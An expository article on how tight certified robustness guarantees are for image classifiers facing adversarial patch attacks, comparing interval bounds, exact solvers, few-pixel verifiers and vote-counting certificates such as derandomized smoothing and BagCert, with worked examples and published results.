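# How tight certified robustness bounds are for individual images under patch attacks

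## What it means to certify one image against a patch

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and an attacker who knows the network can often find small changes to the pixels that make it return a wrong label. In a patch attack, the attacker changes only the pixels inside one small region, the patch, but can set them to any values. The attacker can also print the pattern and stick it on a physical object such as a road sign, whereas an attack that alters every pixel slightly needs access to the camera or the image file.

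Early defences tried to find the patch or blur it away, but attackers could get around them. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested one that smooths abrupt pixel changes. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it kept 78% accuracy under an attack that did not account for the smoothing and 14% under one that did. They then built the first certified defence against patches, a classifier that comes with a mathematical check, the certificate. If the check passes on an image, no patch of the stated size can change the answer. If it fails, some patch may change the answer, or the check may be too crude to prove that none can. A certificate is tighter the less often it fails on images where no such patch can change the answer.

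### The attacker

Write x for the image, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. Let L be the set of allowed patch locations and P the set of allowed contents, and let A(x, p, l) be the image that results from writing content p over location l. The attacker can then produce exactly the images in the set

B(x) = { A(x, p, l) : p in P, l in L }.

In the usual setting, the patch is a single square of known side length, L contains every position inside the image, and P contains every combination of valid pixel values. *CertMask* (2025), a recent example, tests 2×2 and 5×5 squares on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour images in ten classes. These squares cover 0.4% and 2.4% of the pixels. The attacker knows the network and the defence, and Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, also let the attacker choose a new location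 and content for every image. A vandal with one printed sticker has far less freedom, so a proof against the stronger attacker also holds against the vandal, as long as the sticker fits inside the square.

The original image belongs to B(x), because the attacker may write back the pixels that were already there. For the same reason, as Chiang and colleagues note, a proof against square patches also covers any shape that fits inside the square. It does not cover a long thin strip with the same number of pixels, and Metzen and Yatsura see no reason why an attacker should prefer squares. The defender also has to guess the patch size in advance, and the proof does not hold if the actual patch is larger.

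### Robustness of a single image

An image is truly robust when f(x') = y for every x' in B(x). One patched image that f misclassifies is enough to disprove this, but proving it requires an argument that covers every image in B(x).

Classifiers usually compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score, which allows a restatement in numbers. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, treat verification as a minimisation. They write it for small changes to the whole image, but it carries over once B(x) takes the place of their set. For each wrong label c, define

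M(c) = the minimum, over all x' in B(x), of score_y(x') − score_c(x').

If M(c) is above zero for every wrong label c, the image is robust. An attack computes the difference only for particular patched images, so it can overestimate M(c) but never underestimate it. A certificate needs a guaranteed lower bound on M(c), and if that bound is positive for every wrong label, it proves the image robust.

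The classifier f means the whole procedure, including any masking or voting wrapped around the network. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, state their guarantee for this defended model, so an image can be robust even if a patch easily fools the network inside. Their check also needs the correct label, so it works only on labelled test images, and they say they offer no guarantee for individual images in the wild. Without a label, one can use the classifier's own answer instead, but the proof then shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

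The definitions here start from a clean image, but in deployment the input may already carry a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MRCert* that a check on such an input has to account for images that contain up to two patches relative to the clean original.

Certified recovery guarantees that the defended classifier returns the correct label for every image in B(x). Certified detection guarantees only that the system raises a warning whenever a patch causes a wrong answer, so an attacker may still be able to keep it from giving a usable answer.

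### Certified, broken and undecided images

A certificate is sound if it never passes on an image that some patch can break. It is also complete if it never fails on a robust image. Nearly all certificates that work at a useful scale are sound but incomplete. Xiang and colleagues' pseudocode, for example, marks a failed check with the comment "Possibly vulnerable".

An attack has the opposite limitation. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the classifier on the patched image, but if the attack fails, a better search might still succeed. The attack in *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) is about as thorough as a simple attack can be. It tries every patch position and takes up to 150 gradient steps at each, changing the pixels in the direction that most favours the chosen wrong label. Even so, it tests only a small fraction of the possible patch contents at each position.

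When a certificate and an attack are run on the same image, the image is therefore either certified, broken by the attack, or undecided if neither succeeds. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any patch counts as broken, since B(x) includes the original image. No image should be both certified and broken. If one is, the proof or the code contains a mistake. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a benchmark for catching verifiers in that situation, because an implementation bug can make a method unsound even if it is sound in theory.

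Given enough time, a complete method either finds an adversarial example for an image or proves the image robust. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, did this for every test image on one small classifier of handwritten digits. The attack could change every pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it was not a patch attack. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images and proved the rest robust. They note that with a time limit, a complete method leaves some images unresolved.

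Counting over a test set turns the three groups into accuracies. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right when nobody interferes, a certificate passes on 600 of them, and an attack breaks 150 others. Certified accuracy is 60%, attacked accuracy is 75%, and the true robust accuracy is somewhere from 60% to 75%, depending on what the 150 undecided images are really like. In general

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ clean accuracy,

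and the distance from certified to attacked accuracy is the share of undecided images.

A large gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack does not by itself show that the certificate is loose. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that a defended ResNet-50 has a certified accuracy of 60.0% and an accuracy of 85.7% under an actual adversarial patch, a gap of almost 26 points. But that patch targets the undefended network, not the defence, so 85.7% may greatly overestimate true robustness. A stronger attack would probably lower that figure, though by how much is unknown.

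A rise in certified accuracy is also ambiguous, because it can come from a tighter certificate or from a network that resists patches better, and published comparisons often change both. Running two certificates on the same trained classifier and images isolates the difference in tightness, because any image that only one certifies is a robust image that the other failed to certify.

### The largest certifiable patch

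For a single image, the largest patch side length at which the certificate passes is more informative than pass or fail at one size. The true limit, the largest side at which the image is robust, is at least this length and smaller than any side at which an attack succeeds. If the certificate passes at 5×5 and an attack first succeeds at 9×9, the true limit is 5, 6, 7 or 8.

Every 5×5 patch fits inside some 6×6 patch, so an image that is robust at 6×6 is also robust at 5×5. A proof at 6×6 therefore covers 5×5, even if the check fails at 5×5. For changes to the whole image, Tjeng and colleagues mention running the solver repeatedly in a binary search to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification. A similar search for the largest certifiable patch size on a 32×32 image would take about five checks, provided the certificate does not pass at one size after failing at a smaller one.

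A trained model can be certified against patches of different sizes without retraining. In 2021, Metzen and Yatsura evaluated single trained models on CIFAR-10 against square patches of many sizes, and one model still had non-trivial certified accuracy at 10×10. When certified accuracy is plotted against patch size, each point is the share of images whose largest certifiable patch is at least that big. Two certificates may both hold for an image at 5×5, and look equally good in a results table, even though one fails at 6×6 and the other at 9×9.

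### Why nobody checks every patch

The obvious way to test true robustness from its definition is to generate every image in B(x) and run the classifier on each. A square patch of side n has (m − n + 1)² possible locations on a square image of side m. For a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image, that is 28² = 784 locations, few enough to enumerate easily.

Checking every possible patch by brute force is impractical for all but the smallest patches, because the pixels can take so many combinations of values. A 5×5 colour patch has 25 pixels with three colour values each, and each of these 75 values can take 256 levels in an ordinary image file. That gives 256^75, or about 4 × 10^180, possible contents at every location. A machine that classified a billion images per second would need more than 10^170 seconds to check them, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Brute force is barely conceivable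 for a one-pixel patch, which requires classifying some 17 billion images for each test image. A 2×2 patch requires more than 10^31. For the 32×32 patches that Metzen and Yatsura use on 224×224 ImageNet photographs, the number of possible contents has about 7,400 digits.

Having many cases to check does not prove that a problem is hard, since algorithms can often avoid checking each one, but there is some evidence that this problem is hard. In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) study networks whose internal units output only +1 or −1. They argue that deciding whether any window position and pixel values change the network's answer is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time as the problem grows. Their construction lets the window cover the entire image, so the hardness comes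 from the window's contents rather than its position, and the result does not directly settle the case of a small patch of fixed size.

The same paper shows that the difficulty comes from the freedom to set each pixel of the patch separately. The problem becomes easy if all the pixels must share one colour value. With the patch at a fixed position, each unit in the first layer switches at most once as the colour runs through its range. The network's answer cannot change between two neighbouring switching points, so it is enough to test one colour per interval.

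A single exact optimisation problem can include both the patch's location and its content. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) write such a problem in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, but for a more limited attacker, who changes fixed groups of pixels by a bounded amount. They call the exact version impractical for large networks.

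A practical certificate checks every patch location, but it replaces the astronomical number of possible patch contents with a short description of what a patch there could do to the classifier's internal results. For example, a classifier might look at 32 narrow strips of the image one at a time, let each strip vote for one of ten labels, and return the label with the most votes, with ties going to the correct label. If a patch at a given location overlaps eight strips, there are 10^8 ways to assign labels to those eight votes. Only the totals matter, so these reduce to 24,310 different tallies, which a computer can check quickly. If the correct label wins under every tally at every location, the image is robust, because any patch must produce one of those tallies.

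That check is exact for a simplified attacker who can set the eight votes at will. A real attacker has to find one set of pixels that produces all eight wrong votes, and some of the strips may contain only a sliver of the patch. Say the 24 untouched strips give 15 votes to the correct label and 9 to the runner-up, and the other eight vote correctly when there is no patch. The attacker then wins only by turning all eight to the runner-up. If no patch content can turn more than six, the image is robust, but the certificate still fails. More computing time would not help, because the check is already exact for the simplified attacker. A tighter certificate would need to use information about the network that rules out turning all eight votes.

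Metzen and Yatsura's certificate assumes a worst case of this kind. In a footnote, they call its bounds "trivial" but say that computing them requires no extra runs of the network. When they attacked their models with real patches, the scores in the inner part of the affected area flipped easily. Scores near its edge, which are computed from image regions containing only a little of the patch, seemed much harder to flip.

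## Interval bounds and exact solvers: bounding the network itself

The certificate Chiang and colleagues introduced in 2020 works on an ordinary neural network, with no voting or masking around it. For each patch location, it assumes the covered pixels can take any value and computes the lowest and highest possible value of each unit in the first layer. It uses these limits to compute limits for the second layer, and so on up to the label scores. Other researchers had developed this method, called interval bound propagation, for attacks that change every pixel slightly.

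### Passing ranges through the layers

Fix one patch location. Every pixel inside it gets the range 0 to 1, which covers all valid pixel values, and every pixel outside it gets a range of width zero around its own value. Most layers multiply the incoming values by weights W and add constants b. Write lo and hi for the limits of the incoming values, m = (hi + lo)/2 for their midpoints and r = (hi − lo)/2 for their half-widths. The limits after the layer are

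new hi = W m + |W| r + b

new lo = W m − |W| r + b

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. Take a unit that computes 2p − 3q + 1 from two pixels p and q inside the patch. Both midpoints and both half-widths are 0.5, so W m + b is 0.5 and |W| r is 2.5, and the unit's value lies between −2 and 3.

Between such layers, networks usually apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves other values unchanged. ReLU never gives a smaller output for a larger input, so applying it to the two limits gives the limits of the output. The range from −2 to 3 becomes 0 to 3.

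After the last layer, every label has a lowest and a highest possible score. The certificate passes at this location if, for every wrong label c,

lo(score_y) − hi(score_c) > 0.

The left side is a lower bound on the margin M(c) for patches at that location. Chiang and colleagues repeat the calculation at every location and keep the smallest result for each label. On a CIFAR-10 image, this takes 784 passes through the network for a 5×5 patch and 961 for a 2×2 patch. These passes are used only for the proof, and classifying the image still takes one pass.

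### Why the bounds are loose

In the first layer, the limits of each unit are exact because some patch content reaches them. In the example above, p = 0 and q = 1 give −2. From the second layer on, the formulas combine these extremes as if a single patch could produce them all, but the content that maximizes one unit may differ from the content that minimizes another. This is called the dependency problem, and it arises because an interval includes only the range of a value, without information about which pixels change it.

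A single free pixel is enough to show the effect. Let p lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that the margin between the correct label and a wrong one is

0.5 + ReLU(p) − ReLU(p),

where two separate units compute the two ReLU terms. The true margin is 0.5 for every p. Interval arithmetic gives each term the range 0 to 1, so the lower bound takes the first term as 0 and the second as 1, and comes out at −0.5. The certificate fails even though the pixel has no effect on the margin at all.

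Chiang and colleagues remove some of this looseness by subtracting the last layer's weights for the two labels before computing the bound. If a single unit fed both scores equally, its contribution would cancel and the lower bound would be 0.5. This subtraction does not help with two separate units that compute the same thing, or with dependencies in earlier layers.

Splitting the pixel's range does help. Cut it into n equal pieces and bound the margin on each piece separately. When p lies between k/n and (k+1)/n, the lower bound is

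0.5 + k/n − (k+1)/n = 0.5 − 1/n.

This is −0.5 with no split, 0 with two pieces and 1/6 with three. Since p must lie in one of the pieces, the three proofs together cover the whole range.

Linear bound propagation bounds each unit above and below by linear functions of the pixels instead of constants. In the example, ReLU(p) equals p over the whole range, so the two terms cancel and the bound is exact without a split.

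Linear bounds lose precision when the input of a ReLU can be either negative or positive. If q = 2p − 1 replaces p in the example, the input runs from −1 to 1, and no straight line equals ReLU(q) on that range. The tightest line above it is (q + 1)/2, and a simple line below it is 0. The lower bound on the margin is then 0.5 + 0 − (q + 1)/2, which falls to −0.5 at q = 1, no better than the interval bound. With q/2 as the lower line, the best possible choice, the bound rises only to 0.

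### Exactness by splitting cases

Branch and bound turns splitting into a general procedure. A program first computes a quick bound for the whole problem. If the bound is positive, the proof is done. Otherwise the program splits the problem into parts that together cover it, bounds each part, and keeps splitting those whose bounds are not positive.

Cutting up pixel ranges works for one pixel, but cutting each of the 75 ranges in a 5×5 colour patch into three pieces makes about 6 × 10^35 boxes, too many to check. Solvers can split on the ReLU units instead, because each unit has only two cases. Either the input is at most zero and the output is zero, or the input is at least zero and the output equals it. In the example with q, both units give 0 in the first case and q in the second. The margin is exactly 0.5 in both cases, so checking these two cases completes the proof. Once every ReLU's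 case is fixed, the network is a linear function of the pixels, and standard methods can find its exact minimum.

A mixed-integer solver takes all these cases as a single problem. Suppose that a ReLU has input q, which lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and output h. Tjeng and colleagues' encoding adds a variable a, which must be either 0 or 1, and four conditions:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ q,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ q − l·(1 − a).

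The constraints force h to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal q when a = 1. The solver then uses branch and bound to search for the smallest margin over all pixel values and all choices of a. If the minimum is positive, no patch at that location works against that label. If it is negative, the minimising pixel values are a successful patch. Interval or linear bounds supply l and u, and a unit whose range does not cross zero needs no variable a.

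With k units of uncertain sign there are up to 2^k cases, so 30 such units can produce about a billion. A larger patch widens the ranges of the units that depend on it, so more of those ranges include zero. A larger network has more units, and each extra layer starts from ranges that the earlier layers have made too wide. The number of patch locations matters less because each location is a separate problem. Doubling the number of locations roughly doubles the time, and several machines can share the work.

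### How far exact solvers reach

*OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a complete verifier for rectangles placed anywhere in an image. It encodes the rectangle's position and colours as four extra layers in front of the network, so an existing solver can treat the layers and the network as one larger network. The attacker is weaker than a patch attacker because each covered pixel can change by only a limited amount, at most 0.4 in the main experiments.

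Guo and colleagues tested networks with 70 to 1,300 ReLUs that were fully connected, meaning every unit takes input from all units in the previous layer. For a 600-ReLU network that classifies MNIST (28×28 grey images of handwritten digits), proving an image robust against 2×2 rectangles took about two minutes on average, whether pixels could change by 0.05 or 0.4. For 5×5 rectangles, the average rose from 123 seconds at 0.05 to 340 seconds at 0.4, and at 0.4 about 7% of the solver's queries hit their one-minute limit. Guo and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks even if the whole rectangle has a single colour. Goyal and Dutta found the single-colour case easy, but for a different kind of network and a fixed patch position.

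More of the recent work on exact solvers concerns few-pixel attacks, in which the attacker picks any t pixels, adjacent or not, and sets them freely. With t = 1 this is the same as a 1×1 patch attack, so looseness can be measured image by image. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) took the first 100 test images for each of eight classifiers. Calzone, an earlier exact verifier, had already established how many of these images were robust to a change in any one pixel. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen counted how many of those robust images a linear bound could prove robust when it covered all locations in a single calculation. Five of the eight classifiers are shown here. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing, and each unit of a convolutional network takes input from a small neighbourhood.

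| Classifier | Correct | Robust | Proved by the linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 70 | 61 | 0 |

On the last three classifiers, the bound failed to certify any of the robust images, probably in large part because it merges the patch locations. For each unit, the bound is computed as if the attacker changed the pixel that affects that unit most. This pixel differs between units, so the bound in effect allows an attacker to change many pixels at once. This is the dependency problem again, applied to the patch's location. Chiang and colleagues avoid it by bounding each location separately.

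Checking every set of pixels separately quickly becomes impossible as the sets grow. An MNIST image has 1.6 × 10^10 sets of four pixels and 3.2 × 10^14 sets of six. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by checking larger sets. If the classification stays the same when all the pixels in a large set vary freely, it also stays the same when only some of them do. So it is enough to check a list of large sets in which every choice of t pixels lies inside at least one set. Mathematicians call such a list a covering design. For example, with seven points and t = 2, seven sets of three points can cover all 21 pairs.

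Their verifier, CoVerD, first computes a quick linear bound for each set of pixels. If the bound fails, CoVerD splits the set into smaller ones that together cover the same choices of t pixels, and it calls a mixed-integer solver only for sets of t pixels. In one run on an MNIST image with t = 4, CoVerD started with 292,561 sets of about 34 pixels each. Another list had fewer than half as many sets, with about 41 pixels each, but the quick bound proves only 66% of sets that size, compared with 94% at 34 pixels, and CoVerD predicted that the shorter list would take longer. CoVerD completed the proof in 23.49 minutes on eight graphics processors, using 659,326 bound calculations and no calls to the mixed-integer solver.

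In that version, the quick bound lets every pixel in a set change at once, even though the attacker can change only t of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tighten it by counting only the t largest contributions to each unit. In their worked example, a unit has the value 3.95 on the clean input, and its three inputs can lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. The unit's lower limit is −12 if all three inputs may change and −10.6 if only two may. Using the tighter calculation for every unit in the small network raises the lower bound on the output from −1 to 0.05, so a proof that had failed now succeeds. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, the tighter calculation cut the total running time by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07.

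Deng, He and colleagues (2026) present the newest of these verifiers in *FocusBranch*. It can also split a problem by fixing the changed pixels one at a time while the rest can still fall anywhere, and it first samples some cases to predict which way of splitting will be faster. They ran it on 13 classifiers with 384 to 34,688 units, with a limit of 30 minutes per image for most classifiers. They first discarded images on which an attack was already known to succeed. With five free pixels, the verifier proved 641 of the 740 remaining cases, and CoVerD with the tighter bound proved 375.

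The verifier's success rate drops quickly as pixels are added. For a Fashion-MNIST classifier with 4,504 units, it proved all 68 cases with three pixels, 32 of 54 with five and 4 of 47 with six. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tested only three pixels and ten images, on a network with 4,852 units. The verifier settled four of the five images that were candidates for a proof, in about five minutes each. On the largest network, an MNIST classifier, it proved eight of nine cases with three pixels, in 13 minutes on average.

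A proof that a prediction is robust to changes in any four pixels also covers every 2×2 patch, but a 5×5 patch has 25 pixels, far more than these verifiers can handle when the pixels may be anywhere. Most of their computation goes to scattered sets of pixels that no patch could cover. An MNIST image has about 16 billion sets of four pixels but only 729 locations for a 2×2 patch.

An exact verifier for patches could use the covering idea with much less computation. A 6×6 square contains four 5×5 squares, so 196 suitably spaced 6×6 squares cover all 784 locations of a 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image. The verifier would need to split only the squares on which the quick bound fails, and a mixed-integer solver could check any cases still undecided. This looks feasible for networks with a few thousand units. Large image classifiers have millions, so the solver would probably run out of time on many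 of the images that the quick bound leaves undecided.

### Training networks for tight bounds

One can also train a network on which the simple bound works well, instead of improving the bound for a given network. Chiang and colleagues replace the ordinary scores in the training objective with the guaranteed margins at their worst patch location, so that training raises the lower bounds. The ranges inside the patch start at width zero and widen gradually, because training with the full ranges from the start is unstable.

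Going through hundreds of locations for every training image is slow, so they also tried training on only a few. One version picks locations at random. Another trains a second network to predict the guaranteed margins at every location and then favours the locations where they look lowest. With ten labels, at most ten locations can determine the worst margins, so most of the others contribute nothing to a training step. Whatever the training, they checked every location when certifying test images. For 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, they reported these results in 2020:

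| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All locations | 33.5% | 22.0% | 45.8 |
| One random location | 43.6% | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| Ten random locations | 38.8% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| Ten predicted locations | 37.9% | 18.8% | 3.7 |
| Larger network, a few locations | 47.8% | 30.3% | 15.4 |

They also tried merging the ranges of neighbouring locations after the first layer, which reduces computation in the later layers. On MNIST with 5×5 patches, merging groups of 16 locations cut training time from 16.3 to 10.2 hours, but certified accuracy dropped from 59.7% to 38.3%. Merged ranges are wider, and here too the looser bounds greatly reduced certified accuracy.

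The best result, 47.8% clean and 30.3% certified accuracy, comes from a network with five convolutional layers and 17 million parameters. Training it on all patch locations would have taken almost 15 days. Chiang and colleagues put the clean accuracy of this architecture at around 89%, apparently with ordinary training, so certified training lowered it by about 40 points.

The layer formulas suggest why clean accuracy falls so much. Each layer multiplies the half-widths by |W|, so weights of opposite sign add up instead of cancelling. A unit that detects an edge by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour gives zero on an even surface, but its range is as wide as if it added the two. Training can narrow the ranges by shrinking such weights, but the network then loses information needed to tell the classes apart. The table shows the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Going from one random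 location to all of them raises certified accuracy by 16 points and lowers clean accuracy by 10.

After this training the bounds are fairly tight. For 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, Chiang and colleagues report 33.9% clean accuracy, 29.1% under a gradient attack and 24.9% certified, averaged over three networks. Undefended networks had 66.5% clean accuracy and 0.4% under the same attack. For the trained networks, about 4% of images are undecided, meaning that the attack fails on them but the bounds can't certify them. That figure could be off by a few points because the attack was run on only 400 images. Even a perfect exact verifier could therefore add only about four points to these networks' certified accuracy. The drop in clean accuracy from 66.5% to 33.9% is much larger, and no verifier can recover it after training.

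Chiang and colleagues considered their method unlikely to scale to ImageNet. A year later, Metzen and Yatsura reached 86% clean and 60% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the same 5×5 patches by counting votes from small image regions instead of bounding the whole network. They suggest that interval bounds could still be useful in this approach, to limit how much a patch can actually change the votes from the regions it overlaps.

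## Vote margins: checking each patch location separately

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proves robustness without bounding the network's internal computations. Its method, derandomized smoothing, makes many copies of an image, called ablations, each of which keeps one strip or block and hides the rest. A network classifies each ablation, which counts as one vote, and the label with the most votes is the answer. A patch can change only the votes of ablations that contain some of its pixels. If the correct label leads by enough, it still wins even if all of those votes go to another label.

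### Votes from strips and blocks

The method grew out of the same two researchers' earlier defence against few-pixel attacks, in which each ablation keeps a random selection of pixels. On MNIST, the version with the strongest certificates kept 45 of the 784 pixels. There are about 4 × 10^73 possible selections, so the researchers could only estimate the vote from a sample. This defence does poorly against patches because scattered pixels are likely to include part of the patch. In an 8×8 image with a 3×3 patch, four random pixels include at least one patch pixel 46% of the time, while a 2×2 block overlaps the patch 25% of the time. On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, random selections certified at most 13.3% of the images.

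A 32×32 image has only 32 vertical strips of a given width and 1,024 square blocks of a given size, including those that wrap around the edges. The network can classify all of them, so the vote count is exact. For strips four pixels wide, classifying every strip instead of a sample raised certified accuracy from 49.6% to 57.4%.

Hidden pixels get a special value that no real colour has, so the network can tell a hidden region from a black one. For each ablation, the network votes for every label whose score exceeds a threshold, so it can vote for several labels or none. The threshold matters most on MNIST, where many strips are entirely black and a forced vote would be arbitrary. It raised the best certified accuracy there from 22.2% to 53.2%, but added less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10.

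### How many votes a patch can reach

Take a patch m pixels wide whose left edge is in column i, and a strip of width s that starts in column x. The patch covers columns i to i + m − 1 and the strip covers columns x to x + s − 1. They overlap exactly when

i − s + 1 ≤ x ≤ i + m − 1,

which holds for m + s − 1 values of x. The patch's height makes no difference, because a strip runs from top to bottom. A block has to overlap the patch both horizontally and vertically, and there are m + s − 1 suitable positions in each direction. The largest possible number of votes in reach, Δ, is therefore

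Δ = m + s − 1 for strips,

Δ = (m + s − 1)² for blocks.

For a 5×5 patch, strips of width 4 give Δ = 8 out of 32 votes, and blocks of side 12 give Δ = 16² = 256 out of 1,024. In both cases the patch can affect a quarter of the votes.

Write n_c for the number of votes that label c gets on the clean image. A patch can take at most Δ votes from the correct label y and add at most Δ to a wrong label, so it shrinks the lead by at most 2Δ. The certificate passes if

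n_y − n_c > 2Δ for every wrong label c.

A lead of exactly 2Δ is also enough if the correct label wins ties. Levine and Feizi break ties in favor of the label listed first, and their theorem accounts for this. When Δ is a quarter of the votes, the correct label must lead by more than half of the votes.

Wider strips show the network more of the image, so it classifies them better, but the patch also reaches more of them. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off in 2020 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with 5×5 patches:

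| Ablation | Votes in reach | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip, width 1 | 5 of 32 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| Strip, width 4 | 8 of 32 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| Strip, width 8 | 12 of 32 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| Strip, width 11 | 15 of 32 | 92.3% | 45.1% |
| Block, side 12 | 256 of 1,024 | 86.7% | 55.7% |
| Block, side 18 | 484 of 1,024 | 93.5% | 32.5% |

With strips of width 11, the correct label must lead by at least 30 of the 32 votes, so almost every strip has to vote for it. Even so, 45% of the images meet this requirement. On separate test images, strips of width 4 reached 83.8% clean accuracy and 57.6% certified accuracy, far above what Chiang and colleagues got from interval bounds. On MNIST, interval bounds did better, with 60.4% certified accuracy compared with 52.4% for strips.

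Strips protect poorly against wide patches. A patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel high reaches 27 of the 32 strips of width 4, so certification would require a lead of more than 2 × 27 = 54 votes, which is impossible with only 32 strips. A patch 12 pixels wide and two high reaches 15 strips, so the lead must exceed 30. Metzen and Yatsura found that certified accuracy with strips drops to nearly zero for both shapes, although each has only 24 pixels, one fewer than a 5×5 square.

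### A separate condition for each location

The 2Δ rule uses only the vote totals, not the votes' locations in the image. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the resulting loss of tightness with eleven votes in a row. Every third vote is wrong, so eight are correct and three are wrong, and a patch can reach any three neighbouring votes. The lead is 5 and 2Δ is 6, so the rule cannot certify the image. But any three neighbouring votes already include a wrong one, which the attacker gains nothing by changing. Changing the other two leaves six correct votes against five wrong ones, so the correct label still wins.

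Metzen and Yatsura's method, BagCert, checks each patch location separately. For a patch at location l, let k(l) be the number of votes in reach and a_c(l) the number of clean votes for label c, meaning votes that the patch cannot touch. In the worst case, the correct label keeps only its clean votes and a wrong label gets every vote in reach. The certificate therefore passes if

a_y(l) − a_c(l) > k(l) for every location l and every wrong label c.

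Any image that passes the 2Δ rule also passes this one. Suppose the lead over c is greater than 2Δ. The votes in reach contribute at most k(l) to that lead, because each ablation adds at most one, so the lead among the clean votes is greater than 2Δ − k(l). Since k(l) is never more than Δ, 2Δ − k(l) is at least Δ, and therefore at least k(l). The lead among the clean votes therefore exceeds k(l), which satisfies the rule.

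An image can pass the location rule and fail the 2Δ rule. Suppose that 20 of the same 32 strips of width 4 vote for the correct label and six vote for each of two wrong labels. The lead is 14, which is below 16, so the image fails the 2Δ rule. A 5×5 patch reaches eight neighbouring strips, which would hold 3.5 of the lead if it were spread evenly. Suppose also that no window of eight strips holds more than 5 of the lead over either wrong label. The clean votes then keep a lead of at least 9 at every location, which is more than the eight votes the attacker controls, so the image passes the location rule. A window at that limit might contain six votes for the correct label and one for each wrong label. If the attacker turns all eight votes to one wrong label, that label has 13 votes and the correct label has 14.

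The extra checks take little computation when the votes lie on a grid and the patch can affect a rectangle of them. A program can store, for every grid position, the total of all votes above and to the left of it, and then compute the sum over any rectangle from four of these totals. For irregularly shaped patches at very many locations, the 2Δ rule may still be the only practical option.

BagCert also gets all its votes from a single run of one network. Most of the network's convolutional layers process one position at a time, so each position in its 32×32 output depends only on a small square of the image (7×7 pixels in the best CIFAR-10 version). Every output position votes yes or no on each label. By the same argument as for blocks, a 5×5 patch can affect at most 11 × 11 = 121 of the 1,024 positions. Checking 10,000 test images took 43 seconds, compared with 788 seconds for derandomized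 smoothing with blocks.

Metzen and Yatsura ran both rules on the same trained models, so any difference in certified accuracy comes from the rule. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was about three percentage points higher under the location rule than under the 2Δ rule, and their best model reached the 60% mentioned earlier. On ImageNet with 32×32 patches, the location rule raised certified accuracy from 18.9% to 22.9%. The gain might be larger for a network trained to spread its lead evenly, since Metzen and Yatsura trained theirs to increase the lead over the whole image, which is the quantity in the 2Δ rule.

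They also noticed that under the 2Δ rule, their models trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy at almost the same rate as derandomized smoothing with blocks, even though the networks and training are very different. They guess that both methods are close to the best the 2Δ rule allows. Two methods on one dataset are weak evidence for that, but the guess fits the improvement they got from changing only the rule.

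The 2Δ rule is still in use. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists four defences that rely on it and four that check locations separately.

### Why better counting cannot help

Both rules assume the simplified attacker described earlier, who can set every vote in reach at will. Under this free-vote assumption, the location rule is exact, apart from ties. If it fails, there is a location l and a wrong label c for which

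a_y(l) − a_c(l) ≤ k(l).

If the attacker places the patch at location l and gives all k(l) votes to c, label c has a_c(l) + k(l) votes. This is at least as many as the a_y(l) votes the correct label has left. So whenever the rule fails, an attacker who can choose these k(l) votes freely can force at least a tie.

Listing every possible tally adds nothing here. Eight votes can be split among ten labels in 24,310 ways, but we only need to check the nine tallies that give all eight votes to a single wrong label. If the correct label beats a wrong label c when c gets all eight votes, it also beats c when c gets fewer.

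The argument applies to a classifier that counts one vote and returns one label. It does not hold if the classifier combines several votes that depend on the same patch, or if the correct label only has to stay among the top k.

### What one patch can do to the votes in reach

For a single vote, then, any looseness beyond ties comes from the free-vote assumption, which gives the attacker complete control of every vote in reach. Some of those votes may be impossible to flip. When a 5×5 patch overlaps eight strips of width 4, the strips contain 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of its columns, so each of the two outermost strips has only five patch pixels among its 128. Similarly, with BagCert's 7×7 regions, only nine of the 121 positions in reach depend on the whole patch, and 32 depend on four of its pixels or fewer.

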